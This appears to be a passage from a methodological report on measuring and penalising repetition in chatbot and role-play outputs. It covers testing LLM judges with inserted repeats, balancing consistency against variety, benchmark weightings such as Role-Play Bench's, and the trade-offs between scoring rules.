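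Judges might also overlook repetition when the matching replies are far apart. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, asked models 2,000 questions about 100 generated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Even models that could take in a million tokens at once did substantially worse as the conversations grew longer. This is a reason for caution when a model judges months of messages from a companion app. However, a test conversation with 20 replies of 200 words is far shorter than any in the study, and answering questions about a conversation is a different task from noticing that two replies match.

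### Testing a judge with inserted repeats

An evaluator can measure these weaknesses by adding repetition to conversations and checking whether the judge finds it. Suitable conversations have about 20 chatbot replies and little existing repetition, which people should confirm by reading them.

To test for repeated wording, the evaluator copies a sentence from one reply and inserts it 1, 4, 8 or 16 replies later. To test for repeated ideas, they insert a reworded version of the sentence instead. Each combination of repetition type and distance has 50 conversations, for a total of 400.

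Repeated moves need a different test, because giving advice twice in 20 replies is normal. The evaluator could rewrite 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 replies so that each offers sympathy and then advice, worded differently each time, and prepare 50 conversations for each of these three counts. A useful judge should give worse scores as the number of rewritten replies rises.

Another 200 conversations serve as controls. In these, the evaluator either inserts a new sentence of similar length that repeats nothing or rewrites several replies using varied moves. Without these controls, the judge could succeed just by noticing the edits. The judge should also never see the original and edited versions together, because it could then just look for the difference. Tang and colleagues generated the two conversations in each pair separately for this reason.

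When a repeated sentence has been inserted into a conversation, the judge gets credit only if it names both matching replies. Without this rule, a judge that called every conversation repetitive would appear to find every repeat. People should also read the controls that the judge flags, because some may contain real repetition that the evaluator missed. Tang and colleagues checked 120 of their own test pairs by hand and found that 17 had a wrong or ambiguous label.

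The hit rate h is the share of inserted repeats that the judge finds, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of controls that it wrongly flags. A hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 50 conversations per combination, and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a margin of about 4 points with 200 controls.

These rates can correct the judge's later results. If a share p of conversations is really repetitive, the judge will flag a share

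f = ph + (1 − p)a

so p = (f − a) / (h − a). With h = 0.80 and a = 0.10, a judge that flags 38% of a chatbot's conversations implies a true share of 40%. False alarms matter most when repetition is rare. If only 10% of conversations are repetitive, the same judge will flag 17% of them, and more than half of those flags will be wrong.

The correction assumes that real repetition is about as easy to find as the inserted kind. It also requires separate rates for each chatbot. Suppose two chatbots are equally repetitive, each in 40% of conversations, but the judge finds 80% of the cases in one and 60% in the other. With a false-alarm rate of 10% for both, it will flag 38% of the first chatbot's conversations and 30% of the second's.

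The evaluator should run the test with the exact question the judge will answer later. Tang and colleagues found that judges produced somewhat different rankings when they scored conversations one at a time than when they compared them in pairs (the correlation was 0.81). Giving the same test to a few people on a smaller set of conversations shows whether readers would notice what the judge misses.

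The test is cheap enough to repeat whenever the judge changes. In *RankJudge*, the open model Gemma 4 31B cost $0.0023 per comparison, and at that price the 750 conversations described here would cost less than $2. If a judge finds most repeats from the previous reply but few from 16 replies earlier, the evaluator can use software to find distant matches and ask the judge only whether each is a real repeat.

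## Deciding which sameness is wanted

A judge that flags every repeat will also flag repeats that users want. In a small demonstration for *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (October 2026), an article from the podcast network TWiT, presenter Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia in five fresh chats, and it answered Canberra every time. In five more, he asked for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend called Sam. All five messages apologised and cancelled. Three used the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical.

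The answers about Canberra are more alike than the messages to Sam, but only the messages could reasonably count as repetitive. A similarity score calculated from the replies alone would wrongly rank the Canberra answers as more repetitive.

Some of the sameness in the messages was also appropriate. No message gave a reason for cancelling or proposed a new day, because Sargent had supplied neither and the chatbot would have had to invent them. He later added a reason, a new day, a tone, a word limit and two examples of his texting style. Two of the next three replies matched word for word, but the more detailed prompt left little room for variation. These samples are far too small to estimate how often GPT-6 repeats itself.

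### What should stay fixed

Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) wanted consistent outputs for facts and varied ones for creative writing. But one reply often contains both, so an evaluator has to classify the parts of each reply as well as the prompts.

| Part of the reply | Within one conversation | Across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Fixed | Fixed |
| Commitments and invented details | Fixed once made | May differ |
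| Safety advice | Substance fixed | Substance fixed |
| A character's personality and voice | Fixed, unless the story gives a reason for change | Fixed for the same character |
| A requested format | Fixed until the user changes it | Depends on each request |
| Wording, structure, moves and ideas | Should vary where the context allows | Should vary where the prompt allows |

The two columns differ because a chatbot should stay consistent with what it has already said in a conversation. A chatbot playing a sailor can choose any home port in its first reply, so fifty separate samples could reasonably name many ports. Once it has told the user that it comes from Lisbon, it should say Lisbon for the rest of the conversation. Advice may also differ between users, but it should not reverse within one conversation without an explanation.

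Voice is harder to separate from wording because it partly consists of wording. A gruff character may use short sentences and few adjectives in every reply, but can keep these tendencies without using any sentence twice.

### The case that variety and consistency conflict

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied text, but it can make the text incoherent. At temperature T, a token's probability becomes proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at a temperature of 1. Suppose one good token has a probability of 90%, nine other good tokens have 1% each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the total probability of the nine alternatives from 9% to 18%, but increases that of the nonsensical tokens from 1% to 43%.

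Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this problem in 14 language models. They define validity as the probability that a model's output is acceptable, and diversity as

exp(H) / |V|

where |V| is the number of valid outputs and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over them. Diversity is 1 if the model produces every valid output equally often. In a simplified model of sampling, they prove that temperature alone cannot achieve both high validity and high diversity. As the required validity approaches 100%, each point where the text could continue in several valid ways at least halves the maximum diversity. Ten such points would limit it to about 0.001.

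Asking for variety can also produce wrong answers. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, drew five replies per prompt from five models, using several sampling methods. On questions with a single correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, and when answers differ, at most one can be correct.

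Users can also object when a familiar character changes. MiniMax, a Chinese company that runs the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, describes this in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*. When it replaced the model behind a character, even with one it considered better, long-term users often felt that the character's voice was wrong. Some complained on social media or switched back to the old model. MiniMax does not say how many did so.

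Other sources describe similar reactions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found complaints about personality drift within a single model version in 22.22% of discussions about models. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises two natural experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which users expressed more negativity and loss after the companion app Replika removed intimate features and after OpenAI launched GPT-5. The Replika case is weaker evidence about voice, because users lost a feature. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) separates such removals from model changes that leave the companion available but change its behaviour.

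The changes users report may also differ from those a test finds. Many users called the successors to GPT-4o "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims and did not find that empathy had changed.

These reactions are a good reason to keep a character's voice stable, but they don't show that users want the same sentences again. A company that reduces repetition by replacing the model could still upset its users, so an evaluator should check whether the character remains recognisable after the change.

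### Why much of the conflict comes from measurement

The trouble with temperature comes largely from how models rank tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model order-calibrated if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one, and shape-calibrated if it gives each valid token a probability proportional to the number of valid continuations it leads to. Models often met neither condition. In one test, a model had to continue a story that began with "In". The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the token ranked 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", led to a story that a model judge gave full marks.

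The researchers then built a filter that allowed only tokens already found to lead to valid text, and applied it to just the first two tokens of each output. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard filter and 0.25 with no filter. These averages had spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The judge that labelled the tokens agreed with people only 81% of the time.

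In a simpler task, Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state. A filter given only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and full diversity, because the model had ranked the valid tokens first. This shows that validity and diversity do not inherently conflict in this task. The filter is a diagnostic tool that an ordinary chatbot could not use, since nobody can count the valid next words in, for example, a conversation about grief.

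Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about quality. For GPT-4o, replies with more varied vocabulary got clearly lower scores from a reward model. The trade-off between variety and quality became negligible when judges counted differences that mattered for the task and graded quality with a checklist written for each prompt. This comparison favours their method somewhat, because the diversity judges used the same definitions as the prompts that had asked for variety. A five-point checklist could also miss small losses of quality.

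Role-play evaluations often measure consistency and repetition together. The rubric in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) combines repetition and logical consistency in one "dialogue quality" score. *AdaMARP* (2026) includes non-repetitive language in its score for character consistency, which mainly measures whether a character would be recognisable with the names removed. With either rubric, a character who contradicts himself and one who keeps repeating himself could both score 3 out of 5.

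Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2026), in *TalkMatrix*, separated the two qualities. They generated 16 candidate lines for each of six board-game characters in each of six situations, such as the start of a game or a defeat, then chose one line for each combination. One embedding represented what a line said and another represented its style. For each character, they measured

- consistency, as the average similarity in style and content between the character's lines and a reference for that character
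- variety, as the average distance in content between the character's lines in different situations.

A warrior who taunts his opponent at the start and praises a good move later can score well on both. The method also checked that each line suited its situation and that the characters differed from one another. The score for each set of lines depended on its weakest character, situation and requirement, so a strong result in one place could not make up for a failure elsewhere.

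Over 25 scenarios, a model judge gave the chosen sets an average of 6.44 out of 10 and randomly chosen sets 5.46. When the method averaged over characters and situations instead, the scores were about the same as for random choice. The study is modest evidence about what users would prefer, because no people rated the lines and scripted lines are easier to control than a live conversation. But it clearly shows that consistency and variety can be measured at different levels.

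### Characters that fade over long conversations

Consistency and variety do not always conflict. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots that lost their character became, if anything, less varied. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with eight fictional characters such as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000. They also ran each model without a character as a baseline.

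The conversations lasted more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. Each type used two orderings of the messages, for a total of 36 conversations per model. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked test questions at each one, so they could compare early and late answers to the same question.

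A model judge scored the replies for style, staying in character and knowledge of the character's background. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when users made ordinary requests. The longest conversation had about 110,000 tokens, well within the context limit of the model that produced it, so the character descriptions were still in the input. Scores fell less for larger models, but they fell significantly even for the largest.

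The characters lost some of their consistency, and their replies became more like those of the same model without a character. The researchers searched for sets of words that distinguished the two, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the baseline. By the final round they found 41.27% fewer of these sets, with a 95% interval of 36.50% to 45.73%.

The study did not measure whether successive replies repeated each other, so it cannot show that a chatbot losing its character also becomes repetitive. But *ArcANE* (2026) describes generic replies as a widely reported result of losing a character. An evaluator should therefore test characters on ordinary tasks as well as in interviews, and not assume that a drop in consistency has made the chatbot more varied.

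### Contexts that admit few fitting replies

How much variety to expect also depends on what the user has just said. Stasaski calls this "pragmatically appropriate diversity", meaning how much a conversation invites or limits different fitting replies. If someone asks "Are you free tonight?", the answer could be yes, no, a counter-offer or a question about the plan, but if someone apologises for keeping you waiting, most of the replies that fit are versions of "It doesn't matter".

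To test the idea, Stasaski recruited 28 creative writers, who wrote five replies to each of several conversations. The table gives the average diversity of each set of five, measured by the entailment score described earlier, which can range from −20 to 20.

| The last message | Average diversity of the replies |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 7.3 |
| Open question | 6.2 |
| Question beginning with a word such as "what" or "where" | 4.8 |
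| Goodbye | 4.7 |
| Thanks | 2.6 |
| Apology | 2.3 |

Only the difference between yes-or-no questions and apologies was statistically significant in this part of the study. The score also favours yes-or-no questions, because "yes" contradicts "no". Differences were smaller on an embedding measure, although replies to apologies and thanks were still the least varied.

The writers also rated how strongly other conversations invited different replies. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the measured diversity of replies that other people had written, so people can partly predict how much replies will vary. But they don't always agree. One writer gave every conversation the highest rating because "creative options are without limit".

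Stasaski recommends reporting diversity separately for messages that invite many replies and messages that invite few. The distinction also matters within a conversation. A chatbot that answers "You're welcome" to five thank-yous commits a much smaller fault than one that gives the same answer to five open questions.

### Marking the test items

An evaluator can apply these distinctions by marking each test item as fixed, partly open or open before collecting any replies.

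| Mark | Example | What must stay the same | What should vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | What is the capital of Australia? | The answer | Nothing, though the phrasing may |
| Partly open | How many divisors does 196 have? | The answer, nine | The method of solving it |
| Partly open | Cancel dinner with Sam | The cancellation, and any details supplied | The phrasing and tone |
| Open | Tell me a riddle | Only what the user specified | The idea, form and wording |

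Jain and colleagues divide tasks more finely, into eight kinds, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For a maths problem it is a different strategy, for a historical question a different factual perspective, and for creative writing a different element such as plot or setting. They asked 11 people to mark 105 pairs of replies as the same or different, without showing them these definitions. Model judges given the definitions correlated with the majority's labels at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The judges were also told each task's correct category, which they would not always know in practice. Commercial models in the study classified tasks correctly about 85% of the time and open-weight models only about 50%, so people should check the judges' marks.

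*MemBubble* (2026) includes a useful check of whether an open item has several clearly different, plausible answers. If the wording makes one answer obvious, the evaluator should rewrite the prompt or change its mark. Every added condition narrows the choice, as Sargent's extra details did.

The next step is to set the expected variation for each item. *Generation Space Size* (2025) treats a model's range of outputs as something that can be too small or too large. If G_t is the desired set of outputs and G_m is the set that model m could produce, the error is

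ε = | |G_m| − |G_t| |

An evaluator can estimate whether a chatbot varies its answers by the right amount by counting the distinct answers in a fixed number of samples. Suppose ten samples should contain 1 distinct answer for a fixed item, 3 for a partly open one and 7 for an open one. One chatbot gives 1, 3 and 7, while another gives 4, 3 and 4. Both average 3.7 distinct answers, so they would get the same ordinary diversity score. But the average difference from the target counts is 0 for the first chatbot and 2 for the second, because the second gives four answers to a question that has one and too few answers to the open request.

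Like the baselines for similarity, the expected numbers should come from people where possible. For separate samples, ten people can each write one reply, because a chatbot that serves many users takes the place of many writers. The count doesn't measure accuracy, so correctness needs a separate score. A chatbot that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would also have an error of 0.

Contradiction and repetition also need separate scores. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model judge that takes one line at a time and lists the numbers of the speaker's other lines that clearly conflict with it, so a person can check them. An evaluator could run this test alongside a measure of repetition, then report, for example, that 2% of replies contradict an earlier one and 30% needlessly repeat one. The judge's instructions should say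 that changing advice after the user gives new information is not a contradiction.

It is often easier to recognise a wrong reply from a character than to list all the right ones. MiniMax gives the example of a tsundere, a stock character in Japanese fiction who hides affection behind hostility. If she is asked "Do you like me?", a flustered denial or a cold insult would fit, but a plain "Yes, I really like you" would not. That answer might fit much later if the story had led up to it, so MiniMax allows "motivated character evolution".

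### Hard cases

If a user mentions suicidal thoughts in three different messages, the crisis helpline number and the advice to call must stay the same each time. A different number should count as an error unless the user has said they are in another country. The evaluator should remove the number, the name of the service and any required safety wording before counting reused phrases in the rest of the reply. If the chatbot pastes the same paragraph three times and ignores what the user has added, that should count against it, but leaving out the number to sound less repetitive would be much worse.

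A chatbot could look more faithful to a character by constantly repeating the character's catchphrase. In the persona study, Gaston's description includes the line "No one fights like Gaston", and the words "Gaston" and "fights" were among the patterns that identified his replies. The evaluator can set an expected rate from the original film, book or script. If the character uses a catchphrase about once every 15 lines, 20 replies should contain it once or twice. If it appears in 12 replies, at least ten of those uses are repetition. The evaluator can also remove the catchphrase and check whether the character is still recognisable, which would show whether the chatbot has captured anything else.

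A chatbot should sometimes repeat a question the user has not answered. For example, a user asks how much of a painkiller to take, and the chatbot asks whether they take any other medicines. If the user ignores this and asks about the dose again, the chatbot should repeat its question, preferably with a reason, because a safe answer may depend on it. If the user has already answered, asking again is both repetitive and a failure of memory. If the user ignores a question that was only small talk, the chatbot should probably drop it. The evaluator needs to record whether each repeated question was necessary and whether the user had answered or declined it.

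**A tutor's fixed routine.** A Socratic tutor asks questions instead of giving answers, so questioning should have a stickiness close to 1.0. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that a chatbot in this role may gradually slip into direct explanations. That would lower its stickiness and make it look more varied, even though it had stopped doing its job. The evaluator should exclude the required move from the repetition score and check separately that the tutor still makes it. The tutor can still vary its wording, examples and kinds of question, so one that asks "What do you think comes next?" 20 times is repetitive even though it follows its routine.

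## Building a penalty into a benchmark score

After measuring repetition and setting aside the kinds that users want, an evaluator has to decide how the rest should affect the chatbot's score. Role-Play Bench, MiniMax's benchmark for chatbots that play fictional characters, is a useful published example because it scores repetition alongside many other faults. Its results show that repetition can have little effect on a ranking even when a benchmark measures it in several ways.

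### How Role-Play Bench finds faults

Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models by testing them on users of its companion apps and comparing how long people stayed and how many turns they took. Each test could take a week or more, and long-term users often rejected a changed character. MiniMax wanted an automatic test to predict these results. The company could not define an ideal reply, since users want different things from the same character, but it argued that people can agree on which replies are wrong. Its test, Role-Play Bench, therefore counts errors rather than rewarding excellence.

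This reasoning works better for some errors than for others. A reply that switches from English to Chinese halfway through a sentence is plainly wrong, but monotony is partly a matter of taste. Even Mendonça and colleagues' trained annotators often disagreed about repetition. *SlopBench* cites a study in which pairs of annotators labelled texts as slop or not, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.15 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A benchmark that counts only errors can also give full marks to a dull chatbot that makes no mistakes.

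MiniMax sampled 100 character settings in Chinese and 100 in English from a library of more than a million, and its staff wrote scenarios for them. Each model plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, three times per setting. MiniMax reports 300 conversations in total, which fits 100 settings rather than 200. A model judge scores only the character's side. It reads each conversation in pieces of 20 turns, according to the benchmark's dataset page. MiniMax checks the judge's consistency over several samples and calibrates it by hand against the company's own standards. The results were similar when one fixed model played the user in every test.

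Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HER*, a paper from Fudan University and MiniMax, list the faults and their weights.

| Group | Weight | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 50% | Mixed languages, verbatim repetition, physical impossibilities, confused references, contradictions |
| Stories | 25% | Single-pattern phrasing, repeated plot beats, stagnation, low-information filler, abrupt plot turns, acting out of character |
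| Preferences | 25% | Leaving the user nothing to answer, ignoring the user, speaking for the user, needlessly avoiding intimacy |

The first four faults under Stories are the diversity faults. Single-pattern phrasing means reusing the same sentence structures or word choices. Repeated plot beats are story events that recur, such as a character being interrupted three times as he is about to confess his love. Stagnation is dialogue that keeps returning to the same points without moving the story on. Low-information filler is text without concrete detail, and a reply can have this fault without resembling any other reply. None of the four directly covers repeated conversational moves, so a character who comforted the user in every reply, but worded it differently each time, might escape a penalty.

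### How much repetition counts in the total

Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean fewer faults. The total is

0.5 × Worlds + 0.25 × Stories + 0.25 × Preferences

The table gives results for five of the 17 models that Du and colleagues list. The last column is the average of each model's four diversity scores.

| Model | Worlds | Stories | Preferences | Total | Diversity average |
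|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2-her | 80.55 | 79.97 | 97.51 | 84.65 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.62 | 72.21 | 97.05 | 80.63 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.23 | 82.10 | 89.90 | 76.62 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.72 | 83.87 | 93.08 | 75.60 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.96 | 46.23 | 89.40 | 66.39 | 26.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest Stories score but comes fourth overall:

0.5 × 62.72 + 0.25 × 83.87 + 0.25 × 93.08 = 75.60

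MiniMax's own model, M2-her, comes first:

0.5 × 80.55 + 0.25 × 79.97 + 0.25 × 97.51 = 84.65

Worlds accounts for 8.9 points of the 9-point gap. Gemini's lead on Stories is worth only 1 point, slightly less than M2-her's lead on Preferences.

The Stories score is a plain average of six scores, so the four diversity faults together count for one-sixth of the total. Perfect scores on all four would have raised Gemini 3 Pro to 79.0, still behind GPT-5.1. Gemini's actual lead in diversity would put it ahead of M2-her only if the diversity scores counted for about 69% of the total, with the other parts keeping their relative weights.

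GPT-4o shows the effect most clearly. It had the lowest diversity average of all 17 models but came seventh overall, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1, which averaged 60.4 on diversity. GPT-4o's Worlds score was the fourth highest.

Severe repetition also lowers the Worlds score, which includes a fault for verbatim repetition. MiniMax treats this as a basic error because a model tends to copy its own earlier mistakes over a long conversation. If the five Worlds faults count equally, verbatim repetition accounts for another 10% of the total score. A chatbot stuck in a loop could therefore lose points for repeated phrases, monotonous sentences, stagnation and a repeated plot, while one that repeats a pattern in new words loses much less. GPT-4o's high Worlds score and low diversity scores would fit this second kind of repetition, but we can't be sure because the published results give only one number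 for Worlds.

A part's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely the models' scores vary. Preferences carries 25% of the total score, but all 17 models scored between 82.6 and 97.5 on it, so it separates them by at most 3.7 points of the total. The diversity scores separate them by up to 8.9 points and Worlds by up to 25.3, but among the top five models, diversity accounts for a difference of at most 2.8 points. An evaluator should calculate these differences on trial results before settling on the weights.

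M2-her's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval (83.6 to 85.7) is well above GPT-5.1's (79.6 to 81.6). The bigger concern is that MiniMax built the test from its own characters, calibrated the judge to its own standards and uses the results to develop its models. Du and colleagues found that M2-her came sixth of the 17 models on CoSER, a role-play benchmark based on dialogue from novels. Newer models have replaced many of those in the table, so the ranking is mainly useful as an example of how the weights work.

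### The decline after turn 20

MiniMax reports a significant drop in conversation turns in its apps after around turn 20. In the benchmark, most models' writing also deteriorated after turn 20, their plots lost momentum and their replies grew longer. MiniMax believes the longer replies contain more logical gaps, which make later replies worse.

MiniMax doesn't report whether people stayed longer with models that declined less, so these observations don't establish that users leave because the chatbots decline. The first observation concerns real users, and the second concerns models talking to themselves. MiniMax explains the first by saying that shallow role-play depends on novelty.

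The judging method may also have influenced the 20-turn figure. If the judge scores 20 turns at a time, the earliest decline it can detect is between turns 1 to 20 and turns 21 to 40. A chatbot that began to deteriorate at turn 12 might appear to do so only after turn 20. Scoring shorter segments, or segments that start at different turns, would show whether the decline really begins after turn 20.

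Another benchmark found failures in long stories, but no particular turning point. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) ran six models through stories based on 100 films, for up to 100 turns each, and recorded when each run first contradicted the story. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 20 turns without a contradiction in only 42% of runs. The benchmark measures contradiction rather than repetition, and the share of runs without a contradiction can only fall as conversations get longer. A constant 4.2% chance of a contradiction at each turn would give the same result, so the 42% figure doesn't show that models get worse with time.

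As in a conversation, separate scores for early and late parts can reveal a decline in long-form writing, which EQ-Bench also tests. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) applies the 16 criteria of the Longform Writing Bench to each chapter of a story and then to the story as a whole, with a score from 0 to 20 on each criterion. Suppose one chatbot scores 14 on all five parts of a text and another scores 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10. Both average 14. The slope of a straight line fitted to the scores is

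b = Σ(t − t̄)(s_t − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where s_t is the score for part t, and t̄ and s̄ are averages. It is 0 for the first chatbot and −2 points per part for the second. An evaluator can report the slope next to the average, or give the score for the final part, which is easier to understand but less precise.

The slope should not replace the average, because a chatbot that is equally bad throughout also has a slope of 0. The slope also shows only that something declined. To learn whether repetition was the cause, the evaluator needs to calculate the slope for the repetition score.

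### What a 20-turn piece misses

Suppose a character says "You have no idea what you do to me" at turns 5, 35, 65 and 95. A user who reads the whole conversation sees the line four times, but a judge that reads 20 turns at a time sees it at most once in each piece, so it has no reason to mark the line as repetition.

Like human raters who read only a passage, the judge also misses some repetition at shorter distances, when the matching turns fall on either side of a cut. If 100 turns are cut into pieces of 20, 79% of pairs five turns apart fall within one piece, compared with 56% of pairs ten turns apart and 29% of pairs 15 turns apart. If each message counts as a turn, a piece contains only ten of the character's replies, so a phrase that returns in every tenth reply never appears twice in one piece.

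Repeated plot beats are probably the easiest kind of repetition to miss, because a single event can span many turns. If a character is kidnapped at turn 15 and again at turn 70, each kidnapping may look like good storytelling on its own.

Overlapping the pieces helps only a little. If 20-turn pieces start every ten turns, any two turns up to ten apart will appear together in at least one piece, but turns 30 apart never will. Giving the judge a summary of the earlier story can help it spot repeated plot events. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, the judge assesses the whole story from its opening and a running summary. A summary would probably mention both kidnappings but leave out a favourite phrase. The evaluator can find the phrase with the software search described earlier, and give the judge a list of earlier plot events.

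*DynSess* (2026) argues more broadly for judging role-play by the whole session, because most existing methods score isolated replies or go through a conversation turn by turn. Even with a complete session, the evaluator still has to decide how much each fault should lower the score.

### Five ways to apply a penalty

Suppose two chatbots each give 20 replies in a conversation. Chatbot X scores 90 out of 100 for quality, but six of its replies needlessly repeat an earlier one. Chatbot Y scores 80 and repeats itself once. In the table, Q is the quality score, F is the number of repetitive replies, and R is their share of all replies, which is 0.30 for X and 0.05 for Y.

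| Rule | Score | X | Y | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, one-sixth for repetition | (5/6)Q + (1/6) × 100(1 − R) | 86.7 | 82.5 | X |
| Weighted average, 40% for repetition | 0.6Q + 0.4 × 100(1 − R) | 82 | 86 | Y |
| One point off per repeat | Q − F | 84 | 79 | X |
| Three points off per repeat | Q − 3F | 72 | 77 | Y |
| Multiplier | Q(1 − R) | 63 | 76 | Y |
| Minimum standard of at most 20% repetition | Q, or fail | Fail | 80 | Y |
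| Separate scores | Q and R | 90 and 30% | 80 and 5% | Neither |

The same replies can rank either chatbot first, depending on the size of the penalty. Y overtakes X when repetition makes up more than 29% of a weighted average, or when a deduction-based score deducts more than two points for each repeat.

A weighted average lets high quality make up for any amount of repetition. If repetition had a weight of one-sixth, a chatbot that scored 100 for quality and repeated itself in every reply would still get 83.3, slightly more than Y. This may be reasonable when repetition is only mildly annoying, but not when a chatbot is stuck in a loop.

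A deduction is easier to explain, because a reader can trace every lost point to a particular reply. CoSER starts from 100 points and deducts for flaws. Longer conversations offer more chances to repeat, so the evaluator needs to use conversations of equal length or base the deduction on the rate of repetition. The evaluator should also decide whether to deduct points for the same habit under several headings, as can happen in Role-Play Bench.

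A few extreme replies can distort an average penalty. *SlopBench* penalises replies that exceed a requested length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got the worst length score of 18 models, 19.2, although its typical reply was well within the limit. This was largely because three of its 1,120 replies ran to more than 2,000 words each when the prompt had asked for 25 to 70. Capping the penalty for each reply before averaging would have reduced the score to 8.3. One looping conversation could distort a repetition score in the same way, so an evaluator should cap the deduction for each conversation and report the number of loops separately.

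With a multiplier, a chatbot that repeats itself in every reply scores 0, however good the replies are. The penalty also grows with quality. Repetition in 10% of replies takes 9 points from a chatbot with a quality score of 90, but only 4 from one with a score of 40. The evaluator can reduce the penalty by using Q(1 − λR) with λ below 1. Choosing λ is difficult because there is little evidence about how much repetition reduces a chatbot's value to users.

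### Novelty and patience in NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench's utility score, described earlier, works like a multiplier for separate answers to the same prompt, because repeats earn nothing. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use is equivalent to

expected quality of the new answers seen / expected number of answers seen

where the top line adds up the quality of each new answer, multiplied by the chance that the user sees it. With the patience setting of 0.8, a user sees about 4.5 of the ten answers on average.

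In the earlier example, ten copies of an answer with quality 9 lost to ten different answers with quality 5. The copies would win if users saw fewer than 1.8 answers on average, since 5 × 1.8 = 9. Patience therefore affects the ranking much as a weight does, but an evaluator can measure it from how often users ask for another answer.

A single patience setting may not suit every prompt. MiniMax found that users of its apps press the "Regenerate" button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love. Varied answers would probably help them most at those moments.

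The patience setting also affects comparisons between models of different sizes. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, larger models did better when only the first answer counted, but their scores fell faster than those of smaller models as patience increased. Zhang and colleagues also found that more than 90% of 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences scored only a single or best answer for each prompt, which is equivalent to assuming no patience.

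The formula needs changing before an evaluator can use it for successive replies in a conversation. At a patience of 0.8, a repeat in second place loses 18% of the available weight, while a repeat in tenth place loses only 3%. This makes sense for separate answers, since few users see the tenth. But a user who has reached the tenth reply of a conversation has normally seen the previous nine, and may find the tenth identical opening more annoying than the second. Equal weights would be a better starting point.

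### Minimum standards and separate scores

A minimum standard fails any chatbot whose repetition rate is above a limit and ranks the rest by quality alone, so quality can't compensate for severe repetition. With a limit of 20%, however, chatbots with rates of 19% and 21% get very different results, and sampling error can put a chatbot on the wrong side of the limit. The test design described earlier is equivalent to about 450 independent replies, so a chatbot with a true rate of 19% would exceed the limit in about 29% of tests. The evaluator can reduce this problem by failing a chatbot only if its whole 95% interval is above the limit.

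A quality standard is also useful, since a chatbot can avoid repetition by writing varied nonsense. MiniMax discards any signals that fall below a quality floor when it collects feedback for training.

Reporting quality and repetition separately avoids having to decide how much repetition should count against quality. *SlopBench* gives good evidence of how arbitrary that choice can be. Its total score is weighted 35% for excess length, 30% for repeated openings, 20% for uniform paragraph lengths and 15% for overused phrases. The researchers chose these weights rather than deriving them from human judgements. They tried 500 random sets of weights, and none reproduced the full order of the 18 models. Mistral Large stayed in last place in 97% of the trials, but Kimi K2.6 kept first place in only 58%.

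The benchmark's website uses a different formula, which gives 40% of the weight to visitors' votes. The website's ranking and the paper's ranking of the same models have a correlation of only 0.21. Muse Spark 1.1 is first on the website and 17th in the paper.

The website also rescales each measure relative to the best and worst models on the list, so adding models can change the scores of those already there. One model's score fell from 24.6 to 21.8 as the list grew from 18 models to 39. Role-Play Bench avoids this problem because it does not rescale scores this way.

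*SlopBench* also shows how a measure can take up weight without affecting the ranking. All 18 models scored 0 for uniform paragraph lengths in workplace chat, but the measure kept its 20% share of the chat slop score and so lowered that score for every model. If all chatbots get the same score on one kind of repetition, an evaluator should report that result but leave it out of the weighted total.

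A single total can be useful because someone choosing a chatbot needs to pick one, and readers can easily ignore a second column. Developers may also work only on the number that determines their rank. An evaluator who wants a ranking can set a limit on repetition, exclude the chatbots that exceed it, rank the rest by quality, and print each one's repetition score beside it. If a weighted total is unavoidable, the evaluator can state the weight at which the order changes. For the two invented chatbots, X ranks higher if repetition's weight is below 29% of the total, and Y ranks higher if it is above.

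## What happens when models are trained or prompted against repetition

Once a benchmark penalises repetition, developers can raise their scores by training or prompting a chatbot not to repeat itself. Its conversations may become more varied, or it may only avoid the kinds of repetition the benchmark counts.

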